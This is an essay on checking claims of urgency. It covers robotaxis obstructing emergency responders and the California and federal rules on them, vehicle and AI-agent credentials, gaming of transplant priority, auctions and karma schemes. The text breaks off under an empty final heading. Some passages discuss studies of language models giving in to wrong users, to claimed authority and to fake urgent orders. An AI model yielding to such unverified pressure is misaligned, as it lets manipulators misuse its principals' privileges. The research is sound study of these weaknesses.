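Once the ambulance has arrived, its crew needs part of the road for an unknown length of time. The siren rule, under which a car waits until the emergency vehicle has passed, is little help here because the ambulance has already stopped. The car has to work out the boundary of the scene from cones, flares, smoke, hoses, parked fire engines and the gestures of whoever is directing traffic.

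These signals can conflict, as when an officer waves the car past a line of cones. Section 21806 ranks a traffic officer's directions above the duty to pull over. It makes sense to rank them above cones too, since the officer can see what is happening now and the cones reflect an earlier decision. But the car has to tell an officer from a bystander directing traffic, and decide whether a raised palm is meant for it or for the van behind.

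Cones are also easy to misuse. In 2023, activists in California immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Anyone with a cone can stop a car that obeys every cone, but discounting cones may lead a car to drive into a fire scene.

When an automated driving system can't continue, it normally falls back to a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means bringing the car to a safe stop. California's regulation requires companies to describe how the car will do this, including how it will move a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable". Stopping may protect the passengers but block a fire engine behind the car on a narrow street. A drinks robot causes the same problem if it freezes inside the hospital lift when the medicine arrives.

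In August 2025, a driverless car became stranded close to a grass fire outside Redwood City and nobody could redirect it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. A Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to reach the car and move it. The car may have been right to stop, but it needed a way to leave, either on its own or with help from someone who could drive it.

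Designers therefore need to give driverless cars other responses to uncertainty besides stopping. A car that is unsure about a distant siren loses little by pulling over. If it is unsure at the edge of an emergency scene, it may do better to turn around or back away while it still can, and to ask a remote worker for help before it blocks the lane.

### The record

Complaints go back at least to January 2023, when San Francisco's transportation authority asked state regulators to reject a request by Waymo, Google's sister company, to offer commercial rides throughout the city. The authority cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for minutes to hours. It thought the reported cases were a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s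 April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes the authority's objection and the two episodes that followed.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won permission in August 2023 to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire truck. At that time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Cruise lost its driverless permit soon afterwards over a separate crash, in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and over accusations that it had misrepresented that crash to the DMV.

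The second came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. The company has since updated its software to handle dark signals better.

Cortese's office says about 1,500 vehicles stalled that same night. The Assembly's figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably lower. Neither figure shows how often a stopped car was in an emergency vehicle's way.

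Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly paper, but the paper has no count of the emergency responders they blocked over that distance. It also has no comparable figure for human drivers, who miss sirens too. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a driverless car is more likely per mile than a human driver to obstruct an ambulance.

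The December outage points to the danger that cars running the same software can all stop for the same reason on the same night, when the emergency services are also busiest. Human drivers at a dark junction make different mistakes at different times, and most of them get through. A rate per mile would understate the danger of many cars stopping at once.

California now requires companies to report every "immobilization" each quarter, including whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or interfering with an emergency scene. This will improve the data but leave a gap, because the term covers only stops in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. It excludes a car that holds up an ambulance for 90 seconds and then drives off by itself, and one that drives through a fire scene without stopping.

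### The federal letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous several months. The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

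NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A developer can reasonably leave some very rare situations to a remote worker, but a city has fires and ambulance calls every day, so the agency expects cars to handle them as part of normal driving. The failures on its list occur at different steps. A car may fail to detect flashing lights, or it may detect an ambulance but choose a stopping place in its path.

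The letter doesn't give a count of incidents or name a company. It is also not a binding rule and sets no performance standard, as Fischer (2026) observes in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an alert for the law firm Holland & Knight. NHTSA asked developers to bring their solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of July, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to deal with serious safety problems.

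Fischer's alert, published on 31 July, reports no proposals from the companies but describes measures that NHTSA had announced the day before. The agency opened a public docket for comments on new guidance that would cover emergency responders, remote assistance and procedures after crashes. This would be the first update to its automated-vehicle guidance since 2017. The agency is also putting $5 million over three years towards a national performance standard. The measures also allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, so the fleets will grow while the guidance is still in draft.

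Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a more specific proposal in Congress in July 2026, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline that answers responders within 30 seconds. Officials could order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars must support responders, and violators would face civil penalties. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that San Francisco's leaders backed the bill. Much of the bill resembles rules California had already adopted.

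### California's deadlines and fines

California's DMV put a 2024 state law into effect with a regulation of April 2026, whose duties towards emergency responders applied from 1 July 2026. The governor signed a further law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The main time limits are as follows.

| What the company must do | Time allowed | When the clock starts | Applies from |
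|---|---|---|---|
| Answer its emergency telephone line | 30 seconds | An official calls | July 2026 |
| Answer the voice link in the car | 30 seconds | An official asks for help through it | July 2026 |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes | The company receives the message | July 2026 |
| Acknowledge that message | 2 minutes | The company receives the message | July 2028 |
| Dispatch a technician to the scene | Immediately | The company learns of a blocking car, or an official asks | July 2028 |
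| End an obstruction or risk a fine of up to $10,000 per car | 30 minutes | An official asks for a technician | July 2028 |

The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them to do so. A rule now covers delays like the 53 minutes a dispatcher waited in December 2025.

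The deadlines are useful at emergency scenes and for cars that are stuck, but they don't help an ambulance that is already approaching. At 40 mph, it travels a third of a mile in 30 seconds and 1.3 miles in two minutes, so it will usually reach the blocked car before a remote worker answers the phone. Clearing the road ahead of a moving ambulance therefore still depends on the car itself.

When a driverless car crashes or blocks a road, a new law, SB 1246, will require the company to send technicians with the authority and ability to move or tow it. Until the law takes effect, companies have no duty to send anyone, as Conklin (2026) pointed out on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. The DMV has until July 2028 to set reasonable standards for how quickly technicians should arrive, which may vary with traffic, location and the type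 of incident.

City and county lawyers can sue for the fines, which go to the local government that brings the case. A company that fails to dispatch a technician can owe up to $5,000 for each violation. The larger fine, up to $10,000 per commercial vehicle, applies only if the interference lasts more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. At the Redwood City fire, where moving the car took about half an hour in all, a company might have avoided the larger fine. The 30-minute period doesn't start if an officer moves the car without asking for a technician.

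The fine also poorly matches the harm from blocking an ambulance. That harm grows with each minute, and much of it may occur in the first five, but the maximum fine is zero for the first half hour and then jumps to $10,000. Courts must, however, consider the duration and consequences when they set the amount.

Police can now issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for ordinary traffic violations. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because the car seemed dangerous. According to the Assembly paper, the notice has no set penalty, whereas human drivers are fined for each ticket and have their licence suspended after enough of them. The DMV has milder tools than it had in 2023, and can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car, without taking away the whole permit.

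New regulations in Texas will also require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets, after robotaxis blocked responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Licensing lets the state withdraw a company's licence if its cars keep getting in the way. With a good response plan, fire crews can learn how to reach the company and move its cars before one blocks their station.

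### Orders to a whole fleet

Under California's two-minute rule, an official sends the company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area by an address, a junction, coordinates or any other customary method and states how long the closure should last. The company then directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Officials can extend the closure if the emergency lasts longer than they expected.

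With such an order, a car doesn't have to interpret the scene itself. A car half a mile away can't see the smoke or the cones, but the order lets it take another route and avoid the scene entirely. The order also establishes which claim takes priority, so the car doesn't have to weigh a passenger's trip against a situation it only partly perceives. One message can redirect hundreds of cars. The official who sends it may also know that three more engines are on the way, which no sensor on a robotaxi could detect.

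An official's message to keep driverless cars out of an area takes time to work, however. The company has two minutes to instruct its fleet. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars inside the area must then leave and no others may enter, and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. But the regulation sets no deadline for the area to be empty. A car driving at 20 mph covers two thirds of a mile in two minutes, so it could be well outside the area when the official sends the message and in the middle of it when the company instructs its fleet.

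An order to clear an area can also create the obstruction it was supposed to prevent if the departing cars all leave by the street that the fire engines are using to come in. A street address is a vague boundary, so one company might clear the block and another the whole neighbourhood. The wider the area, the more passengers end up far from where they were going. Officials could avoid some of this by sending a precise boundary and naming the roads to keep free, though a dispatcher in the first minutes of a large fire may not have time to draw a map.

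A lost connection is a more serious weakness, because it prevents the car from receiving the order. California requires companies to monitor the link to each car continuously, using a redundant network, and to describe what the car does if the link fails or weakens. From 2028, companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they project they may need at once. An earlier version of SB 1246 would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. The enacted law leaves the number to the companies, which have a financial reason to plan for low demand.

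The law also waives the duty of immediate remote help when a wider phone network failure cuts off the car. That is reasonable, since a robotaxi company can't repair the network. But earthquakes, large fires and power cuts can bring down phone networks and fill the streets with ambulances at the same time. A car should therefore follow the last order it received until that order expires. It should also be able to recognise lights, cones and officers with its own sensors, which are all it has if the network fails before any order arrives.

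Central orders also let one mistake affect many cars. A car that misreads a cone blocks one lane, but a wrong boundary or a bug in the company's software can misdirect all of its cars in the city. SB 1246 partly addresses this risk. When a failure across a fleet may impede an emergency response, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are and what state they are in, and send technicians to those it can't recover remotely.

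A false order could do similar damage. The law lets officials across the state, including dispatchers, police officers and other first responders, send orders by "commonly available communication methods". That makes the system easy to use in a hurry, but someone who convincingly poses as a dispatcher could clear a district of driverless cars with one message. Companies have two minutes to act on each message, which leaves little time to verify it unless it includes proof that it is genuine, such as a digital signature.

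## Checking that claimed urgency is real

When a company receives an order to move its driverless cars out of a district, it has to check who sent the order, whether the sender is authorized to give it, and whether there is an emergency in the district now. A signed credential can settle only the first two points, because the issuer signs it before the emergency happens. For example, an ambulance with valid credentials may be carrying a patient in cardiac arrest or running a routine errand.

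### Vehicle credentials, from issue to revocation

Some traffic signals turn green when an ambulance requests it by radio. If they accepted every such request, anyone with a transmitter could turn the lights green. Connected vehicles therefore sign their messages and carry certificates in the IEEE 1609.2 format.

The process starts when a vehicle's radio unit enrols with a credential management system. Schneeberger, Anderson and O'Hara (2019), in *Provider Service Identifiers (PSID) and Service Specific Permissions (SSP) Technical Primer*, a guide for the US Department of Transportation, explain that the unit must enrol for each application it will use and for any special privileges. Somebody has to confirm at this point that the vehicle really is an ambulance, because every later check relies on that confirmation. Errors are also expensive to fix, since technicians who install roadside units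 with the wrong permissions may have to take them down from their poles and set them up again.

The issuer then writes the permissions into two fields of the certificate. The first is a number that identifies an application, such as warnings at junctions. The second, the "service specific permissions", lists what the holder may do within that application. At a traffic signal, the second field can allow an ambulance to preempt the lights but a bus only to request priority. SAE International's *Minimum Requirements to Support Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption* (2025) specifies the radio messages for both kinds of request, including the junction's reply.

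The second field is optional. SAE International's *Service Specific Permissions and Security Guidelines for Connected Vehicle Applications* (2020) advises designers to define it when activities within an application belong to different roles or carry different security risks. Pilot projects in New York, Tampa and Wyoming found no such definitions for many of their applications and had to write their own with their suppliers. They also tried to add permissions to the basic message in which every vehicle broadcasts its position and speed. Schneeberger and colleagues report that the projects dropped this after others in the field objected to deciding at enrolment what a vehicle may do.

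The ambulance signs each request with the secret key that matches its certificate. The receiver checks the signature, the expiry date, and whether the certificate permits this kind of request. *TLS Authentication Using Intelligent Transport System (ITS) Certificates* (Msahli, Cam-Winget and colleagues, 2020) points out that the receiver can accept or refuse immediately, without contacting a remote server, because the permissions are in the certificate. Speed matters because the radios reach only 300 to 500 metres, which an ambulance doing 60 mph covers in 11 to 19 seconds.

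If someone steals a unit or misuses it, the authorities have to revoke its certificate. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a policy from an association of car and telecoms companies, assigns separate bodies to deal with misbehaviour, sign the list of revoked certificates and distribute that list. A traffic signal that hasn't received the latest list will still accept the stolen unit, which is a good reason to issue certificates that expire quickly.

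An ambulance on its way to lunch passes all of these checks, because the certificate describes the vehicle and not the trip.

### Credentials for AI agents

Proposals for identifying AI agents mostly cover whom an agent represents and what it may do. Agents often log in as their users, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens, which are short-lived digital passes, that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. The credential in *Binding Agent ID* (2025) identifies the agent, its user and its task. It also includes a security level and the scope and duration of the permission, but nothing about priority or urgency.

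The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for what the caller then requests. A hospital could likewise let any robot message the drinks robot but let only a few ask it to leave the lift.

Even a trustworthy agent with the right permissions can make a false claim. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a valid token does not stop an attacker from tricking an agent with misleading input into using its privileges against the wrong target. For example, if someone sends the medicine robot a fake order marked urgent, the robot will claim the lift in good faith and with a genuine signature.

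*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents with different principals, does include priority. Before acting, each agent announces its goal, the resources it will touch and a priority. Under the protocol's strictest security setting, a coordinator verifies credentials with their issuer and rejects agents that appoint themselves arbiters. The description of that setting includes no check on the priority, which the agent declares for itself. Qian and colleagues test attacks such as unregistered senders and missing credentials, but not an inflated priority.

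In one of their demonstrations, two agents based on Claude are trying to edit the same files, Alice's to fix a security flaw and Bob's to remove duplicated code. Alice's agent describes the flaw as critical and proposes to go first. Bob's agent agrees that the fix is urgent and waits. That was the right decision, because the researchers had planted a real flaw. The demonstration doesn't show what Bob's agent would have done if Alice's had described a cosmetic change as critical.

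Two other proposals come closer to checking present need. Each time someone relies on an agent's authority, the protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) examines the evidence and whether it is still current, then issues a single-use credential with limits on each transaction and on the total. The protocol checks authority to act, but a hospital could adapt the idea by having its pharmacy system sign a statement that covers one delivery and expires after ten minutes. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) proposes that every claim between agents carry its source, verification status, a confidence grade and an instruction to treat it as a hypothesis to test, but acknowledges that some claims will go untested because nobody will pay for the test.

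### Evidence of present need

An agent's own sensors provide the most direct evidence, since a car that detects flames can confirm the fire itself. But sensors have a short range, so the drinks robot can't see a patient three floors up. A dispatcher's record can support claims beyond that range by linking a vehicle to an incident, a place and a time, although it goes out of date if nobody closes the incident. A second source helps only if it is independent. If the ward's computer repeats what the medicine robot told it, its message adds no evidence. An auditor can also check afterwards whether a patient received the drug, which is too late to decide who gets the lift but can discourage later false claims.

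Evidence of urgency is much weaker if the claimant can produce it at will. Before March 2002, for example, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all others waiting for liver transplants in the United States, and the hospitals competing for livers decided whom to put in intensive care. A reform then replaced this rule with a score based on three blood measurements, which are much harder to manipulate.

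*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the reform with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though recipients were somewhat sicker after the reform.

Snyder then compared areas where a single transplant centre had no local rival with areas where several centres competed for the same livers.

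| Transplant centres in the area | Recipients from intensive care before the reform | After the reform | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 points |
| Several | 26.8% | 14.1% | 12.7 points |

Medical need does not easily explain the extra fall of about 9 points in competitive areas. After the reform, the average sickness score of recipients who came from intensive care rose from 26.0 to 31.3 in areas with several centres, but only from 29.4 to 30.7 in areas with one. Hospitals facing competition had apparently been filling intensive care beds with healthier patients. Snyder quotes a press account of the University of Illinois programme in Chicago, where some of these patients reportedly spent weekends at home and one was at a restaurant when a liver became available. The university paid a $2 million fine.

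But Snyder found no evidence that the livers went to the wrong people. Each centre seems to have moved its own sickest patients up the list, so the exaggerations roughly cancelled out. The practice still wasted intensive care beds, and a centre that refused to join in would have risked losing livers to its rivals.

Claimants can also change the facts that a rule counts as evidence. In 2018, new US rules for heart transplants gave a high rank to patients on a balloon pump, a device that helps the heart, if they also met strict measurements of heart function. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that the share of high-urgency candidates on balloon pumps then rose from 12% to 42%, excluding those on heart-lung machines. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review, calls the increase unsurprising given the higher priority. These patients really were on pumps, many may have needed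 them, and deaths on the waiting list fell over the same period. But if doctors choose a treatment partly because it raises a patient's rank, the treatment becomes a poorer guide to how sick the patient is. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that designers should plan for such strategic behaviour when they write the rules.

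### How likely a claim has to be

An agent often has to decide before it has much evidence. Write $p$ for the probability that a claim is real, $L$ for the loss that yielding would avoid if it is, and $c$ for the cost of yielding. The agent should yield when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

For the drinks robot, $c$ is 2 and $L$ is 200, which gives the 1% threshold of the lift example.

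Suppose false claims become so common that only 5 in every 1,000 claims are real. Yielding to all 1,000 loses 2,000 units. Refusing them all loses 1,000 units, because each of the five real deliveries of medicine loses 200. Refusing now loses less overall, but it fails every patient who needs the drug.

Fairly weak evidence is enough to change that. The odds that a claim is real start at 5 to 995, and the robot needs odds of 1 to 99. Any sign that is a little more than twice as common among real claims as among false ones will raise the odds that far. Suppose the pharmacy's records show an open urgent order for 90% of real claims and, through error or fraud, for 5% of false ones. A claim with a matching order then has about an 8% chance of being real, well above the 1% threshold.

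Checking takes time, though, and the lift stands idle meanwhile. Each minute costs the drinks 1 unit and, if the claim is real, costs the medicine 20. If a check takes $d$ minutes and always gives the right answer, the expected loss is

$$d(1 + 20p) + 2p.$$

The check is worth making if the loss from checking is less than both the loss of 2 from yielding immediately and the average loss of $200p$ from refusing. How long a check can take and still be worthwhile therefore depends on how many claims are real.

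| Share of claims that are real | Best choice without a check | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Refuse | 54 seconds |
| 1% | Either | 99 seconds |
| 10% | Yield | 36 seconds |
| 50% | Yield | 5 seconds |
| 90% | Yield | 0.6 seconds |

Verifying a signature takes a fraction of a second, so the robot should almost always do it. Calling the ward might take a minute, which is worthwhile only when real claims are rare enough that the robot is close to its threshold. If nine claims in ten are real, the robot should let the medicine go first and do any slower check afterward.

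### Urgent wording and language models

Urgent wording is poor evidence of urgency, because an agent making a false claim can write "patient dying" as easily as one with a real emergency. An agent built on a language model reads such messages all the time, so it matters whether wording alone can change its behaviour.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested how seven models respond when a user disagrees with them. Sometimes the user was right and sometimes wrong, and the researchers counted how often each model gave in. If $H$ is the share of cases in which it gave in to a user who was right, and $F$ the share in which it gave in to one who was wrong, its ability to tell them apart is

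$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that gives in 84% of the time when the user is right and 16% when the user is wrong scores about 2. A model that always refuses can't be fooled, but it has no ability to tell the two apart. The same measure would suit yielding, since a robot that never leaves the lift resists every false emergency and fails every real one.

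Only the two GPT-6 models distinguished well between users who were right and users who were wrong. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models gave in more readily, and four got worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Stronger wording made little difference. Instructing the models to change an answer only on checkable grounds mainly changed how readily they gave in, and it helped just one model better distinguish right users from wrong ones.

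The models did better when they had a fact to check. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents who could change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. Ministral 3B, a small model, broke it mainly when users claimed authority. This suggests giving the drinks robot a similar rule, to leave the lift if the hospital's order system confirms an urgent delivery, whatever the message says.

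Basta and colleagues tested claims of authority, repetition and citations, but not urgency. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that emotional pressure, which is similar to urgency, had little effect. Across eight models, the model adopted an answer 15.0% of the time when it was simply repeated and 13.2% of the time when the wording was emotional. Most models that gave in did so the first time they were pressed.

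Urgent wording affects how models handle time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated against a clock. Some saw a countdown at every turn, while others saw only a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The reminder led to more deals than the countdown, even though it contained less information. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that nearly all models gave shorter answers when a prompt sounded urgent, with almost no change in accuracy on the easier tests. Neither experiment tested whether an agent would give up its principal's place to a stranger, so it is still unknown how often urgent wording would cause this.

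A model can also misjudge the urgency of honest messages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that a model rated the same crisis differently depending on the language of the prompt, while people from different language groups largely agreed. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2025) added prediction errors to a simulated queue that sorts requests by predicted urgency. With the errors, the most urgent requests waited 3.5 times as long, but the average wait fell slightly, so an operator who watched only the average would have thought the queue was working better.

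### Audits and penalties

If an agent can't check a claim in time, it can at least make lying unprofitable. Suppose a false claimant gains $g$, and an auditor later catches the lie with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $F$. Lying loses money on average when

$$qF > g, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad F > \frac{g}{q}.$$

If a false claim gains the claimant 2 units and has a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty has to exceed 40. A hospital could reach that 5% by auditing one claim in ten and recognising half of the false ones it audits. Auditing twice as many would halve the necessary penalty to 20. The penalty also has to grow with the gain, so at a 5% chance of detection, a claimant who saves 100 units by lying must face a penalty of more than 2,000.

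Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly condemn 1% of honest claims, an honest claimant facing a penalty of 41 loses an average of 0.41 units per claim. That shouldn't deter anyone who stands to lose 200, but people may fear a penalty more than the arithmetic justifies. Penalising only claims that the claimant had no good reason to believe is therefore safer than penalising every mistaken claim. If the medicine robot relays a fake order in good faith, the penalty should fall on whoever sent the order, not on the robot.

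Someone must also be able to collect the penalty. If an agent can make a false claim, discard its identity and return under a new one, a penalty of 40 deters it no more than a penalty of zero. Agent credentials help by tying each claim to a principal who can pay, or to a deposit. They are less useful for detecting false claims. Trading agents can also make false statements, and their principals may not find out until an auditor does. Where no later record can show how urgent a need was, a designer can instead ask claimants to bid for their place.

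### Yielding first and auditing later

Checking a claim first can delay the response to a real emergency, so in the lift case the drinks robot should yield immediately and the hospital should audit the claim later. The robot loses 2 units, and the hospital can compare the claim with pharmacy records that evening and make the claimant compensate the caterer if it was false. This works because the loss is small, the lift is soon free again, and the hospital knows who made the claim.

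The US heart transplant system uses the same approach, though those conditions don't hold there. If a patient doesn't meet the criteria for a high rank, the hospital can request an exception. The patient gets the higher rank immediately, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,508 adults in the national registry who had such requests between October 2018 and May 2025. Requests took a median of three days to reach the board, and 3,007 of the patients (26.1%) received a heart before theirs did.

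The boards later denied the requests of 174 of these patients, who had already received their hearts. For 163 of the transplants, the researchers could trace the order in which hospitals would otherwise have received offers, and they estimated that the recipients had passed 11,374 other candidates. That number overstates the direct loss, since each heart could have gone to only one of the candidates its recipient passed. Within six weeks, 163 of the candidates who were passed over had died or become too ill to stay on the list. The study can't show how many of them an earlier offer would have saved.

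The penalties also appear weak. Boards approved 96.9% of requests. A hospital that transplants a patient whose request is later denied can face disciplinary review, but Ahn and colleagues found no public record of whether any of the 174 cases led to consequences.

They recommend reviewing requests before patients get the higher rank. They point out that only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant while their requests were on the way to the board. But patients already had the higher rank during that time and many were getting hearts, so more might have died without it. Their comparison with livers is stronger evidence. A national board has reviewed liver exceptions in advance since May 2019, and Ahn and colleagues report that decisions became faster and approvals rarer without affecting deaths on the waiting list.

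Yielding first can also fail for something as replaceable as a lift if many false claims arrive before the first audit. A hospital could limit this by allowing each claimant three unaudited claims at a time, so the caterer would lose at most 6 units to one dishonest claimant before somebody looks at the records. The limit has to apply to the principal, because a firm with fifty robots could otherwise make 150 such claims. A fourth claim may still be a real emergency, so the drinks robot should check with the pharmacy before it leaves the lift rather than refuse outright.

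## Making false urgency costly when it cannot be checked

An audit can't verify some claims of urgency afterwards, such as how much a caterer's client would have minded cold coffee. In such cases, a designer can require the claimant to give something up to go first, so that it has its own reason not to ask when its need isn't urgent.

If claimants lose nothing by exaggerating, as in the lift example, they all report the highest urgency they can, and the choice between them becomes random. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats random allocation as the expected result of any rule that relies on such reports.

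### A second-price auction for one slot

Charging agents to go first gives them a reason not to exaggerate their urgency. Suppose a hospital, a laboratory and a caterer each have a robot waiting for the same lift. Going first is worth $200 to the hospital, $60 to the laboratory and $2 to the caterer. Each robot sends the lift's owner a sealed bid, and the highest bidder goes first and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what going first is worth to them, the hospital's robot goes first and pays $60.

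No bidder can gain by bidding anything other than what the slot is worth to it. Suppose the slot is worth $60 to the laboratory and the highest bid from the others is $40. If the laboratory bids $60, it wins, pays $40 and comes out $20 ahead. A bid of $100 would win at the same price, and a bid of $30 would lose the slot. If the highest other bid is $200, a $60 bid loses and the laboratory pays nothing, but with a $250 bid it wins and pays $200 for a slot worth $60.

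In general, write $v$ for what the slot is worth to a bidder, $b$ for its bid and $m$ for the highest bid among the others. Its gain is

$$v - m \ \text{ if } b > m, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } b < m.$$

The bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays. A bid of $v$ wins whenever $v$ is greater than $m$, which is exactly when winning is profitable. If winners paid their own bids, the hospital would try to guess the laboratory's bid and offer slightly more. If it guessed too low, say $50, the laboratory would go first.

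The payment also has to go to someone whose bid didn't set it, such as the lift's owner. Paying the $60 to the laboratory seems fair because it has to wait, but the laboratory would then have a reason to bid $199 and collect $199.

In repeated auctions, agents can also bid falsely today to get a better price tomorrow if the owner adjusts prices to recent bids. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, simulated agents that learned by trial and error how to report their needs over 1,000 rounds. When the planner updated its internal prices after every round, the agents learned to misreport, and the resource often went to the wrong agent. They reported almost truthfully under a scheme that combined a general form of second-price payment, prices that stayed fixed for long stretches, and random trial rounds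 that penalized lying immediately.

### What money measures

The objection that money bids reflect wealth as well as need has delayed road pricing for decades. American drivers nicknamed paid express lanes "Lexus lanes". Elokda and colleagues (2025) recount that William Vickrey, whose work on auctions underlies the second-price rule, proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952. Manhattan began charging drivers only in early 2025, at a peak toll of $9 instead of the $15 first planned.

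Blockchains already have a market in which software buys its place in line. Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain, adds transactions in blocks of limited size. Every sender pays a base fee for each transaction. The protocol sets this fee based on how full recent blocks were, then destroys it. Senders can add a priority fee, which goes to whoever proposes the block, so proposers have a reason to choose transactions with higher priority fees. Many senders are bots. When a token's price differs between two exchanges, the first bot to trade takes the profit, so bots outbid each other until much of the profit goes to the proposer.

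False urgency is expensive in this market, and people who can wait pay less. But the fee reflects the bidder's profit, which can come at someone else's expense. In a "sandwich" attack, a bot detects a large pending purchase, pays to buy just before it, and sells just after that purchase raises the price. The original buyer pays more because the bot bought first. An agent that always yields to the highest payer may therefore be yielding to whoever gains most by harming it.

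### Karma

*Karma* is a currency that claimants can get only by taking part in the sharing. Nobody can buy or sell it, so outside wealth doesn't help. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022), karma is valuable only for the future access it gives.

Each user has an account and starts with the same number of credits. When two users want the same resource, each submits a sealed bid no larger than its balance. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid. The system then shares out all the payments from that round equally among all users. If a user has $k$ credits, pays $p$ and receives a share $g$, its new balance is

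$$k' = k - p + g,$$

with $p = 0$ for a user that yielded. The total number of credits never changes, so the scheme can run indefinitely without anyone issuing more.

The 2024 paper illustrates this with three cars that meet in pairs at junctions. Each car starts with 9 credits. Other pairs meet at the same time, and the winners' payments average out to a 3-credit share for each car.

| Encounter | Goes first | Yields | Balances afterwards |
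|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple, in a hurry, bids 6 | Blue bids 2 | Purple 6, blue 12 |
| 2 | Blue, in a hurry, bids 6 | Orange bids 3 | Blue 9, orange 12 |
| 3 | Orange, in a hurry, bids 6 | Purple bids 1 | Orange 9, purple 9 |

After three encounters every car has 9 credits again. Each has gone first once, when it was in a hurry, and yielded once, when it wasn't.

A selfish driver has good reason to save credits for such days. A simpler example in the 2025 paper shows why. Each commuter has one token to spend on using a fast lane on one of two days. The lane has room for half of the commuters. Each day, a commuter's urgency is equally likely to be low (1) or high (5).

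A commuter whose urgency is low on the first day does better to save the token, whatever the others do. Spending it that day gains at most 1. Saving it is worth least if everyone else saves theirs too, because only half of them then get in on the second day. Even then, the saved token is worth 1.5 on average, because urgency on the second day averages 3.

With low urgency $u_l$ and high urgency $u_h$, the same comparison gives

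$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{u_l+u_h}{2} > u_l, \quad \text{that is,} \quad u_h > 3u_l.$$

If high urgency is less than three times low urgency, saving is not always best, but it is still the best response when everyone else is honest. To set a fixed supply of tokens correctly, the designer also has to know how often people are in a hurry. Karma doesn't require this because bids can rise and fall.

### The experiment with 400 people

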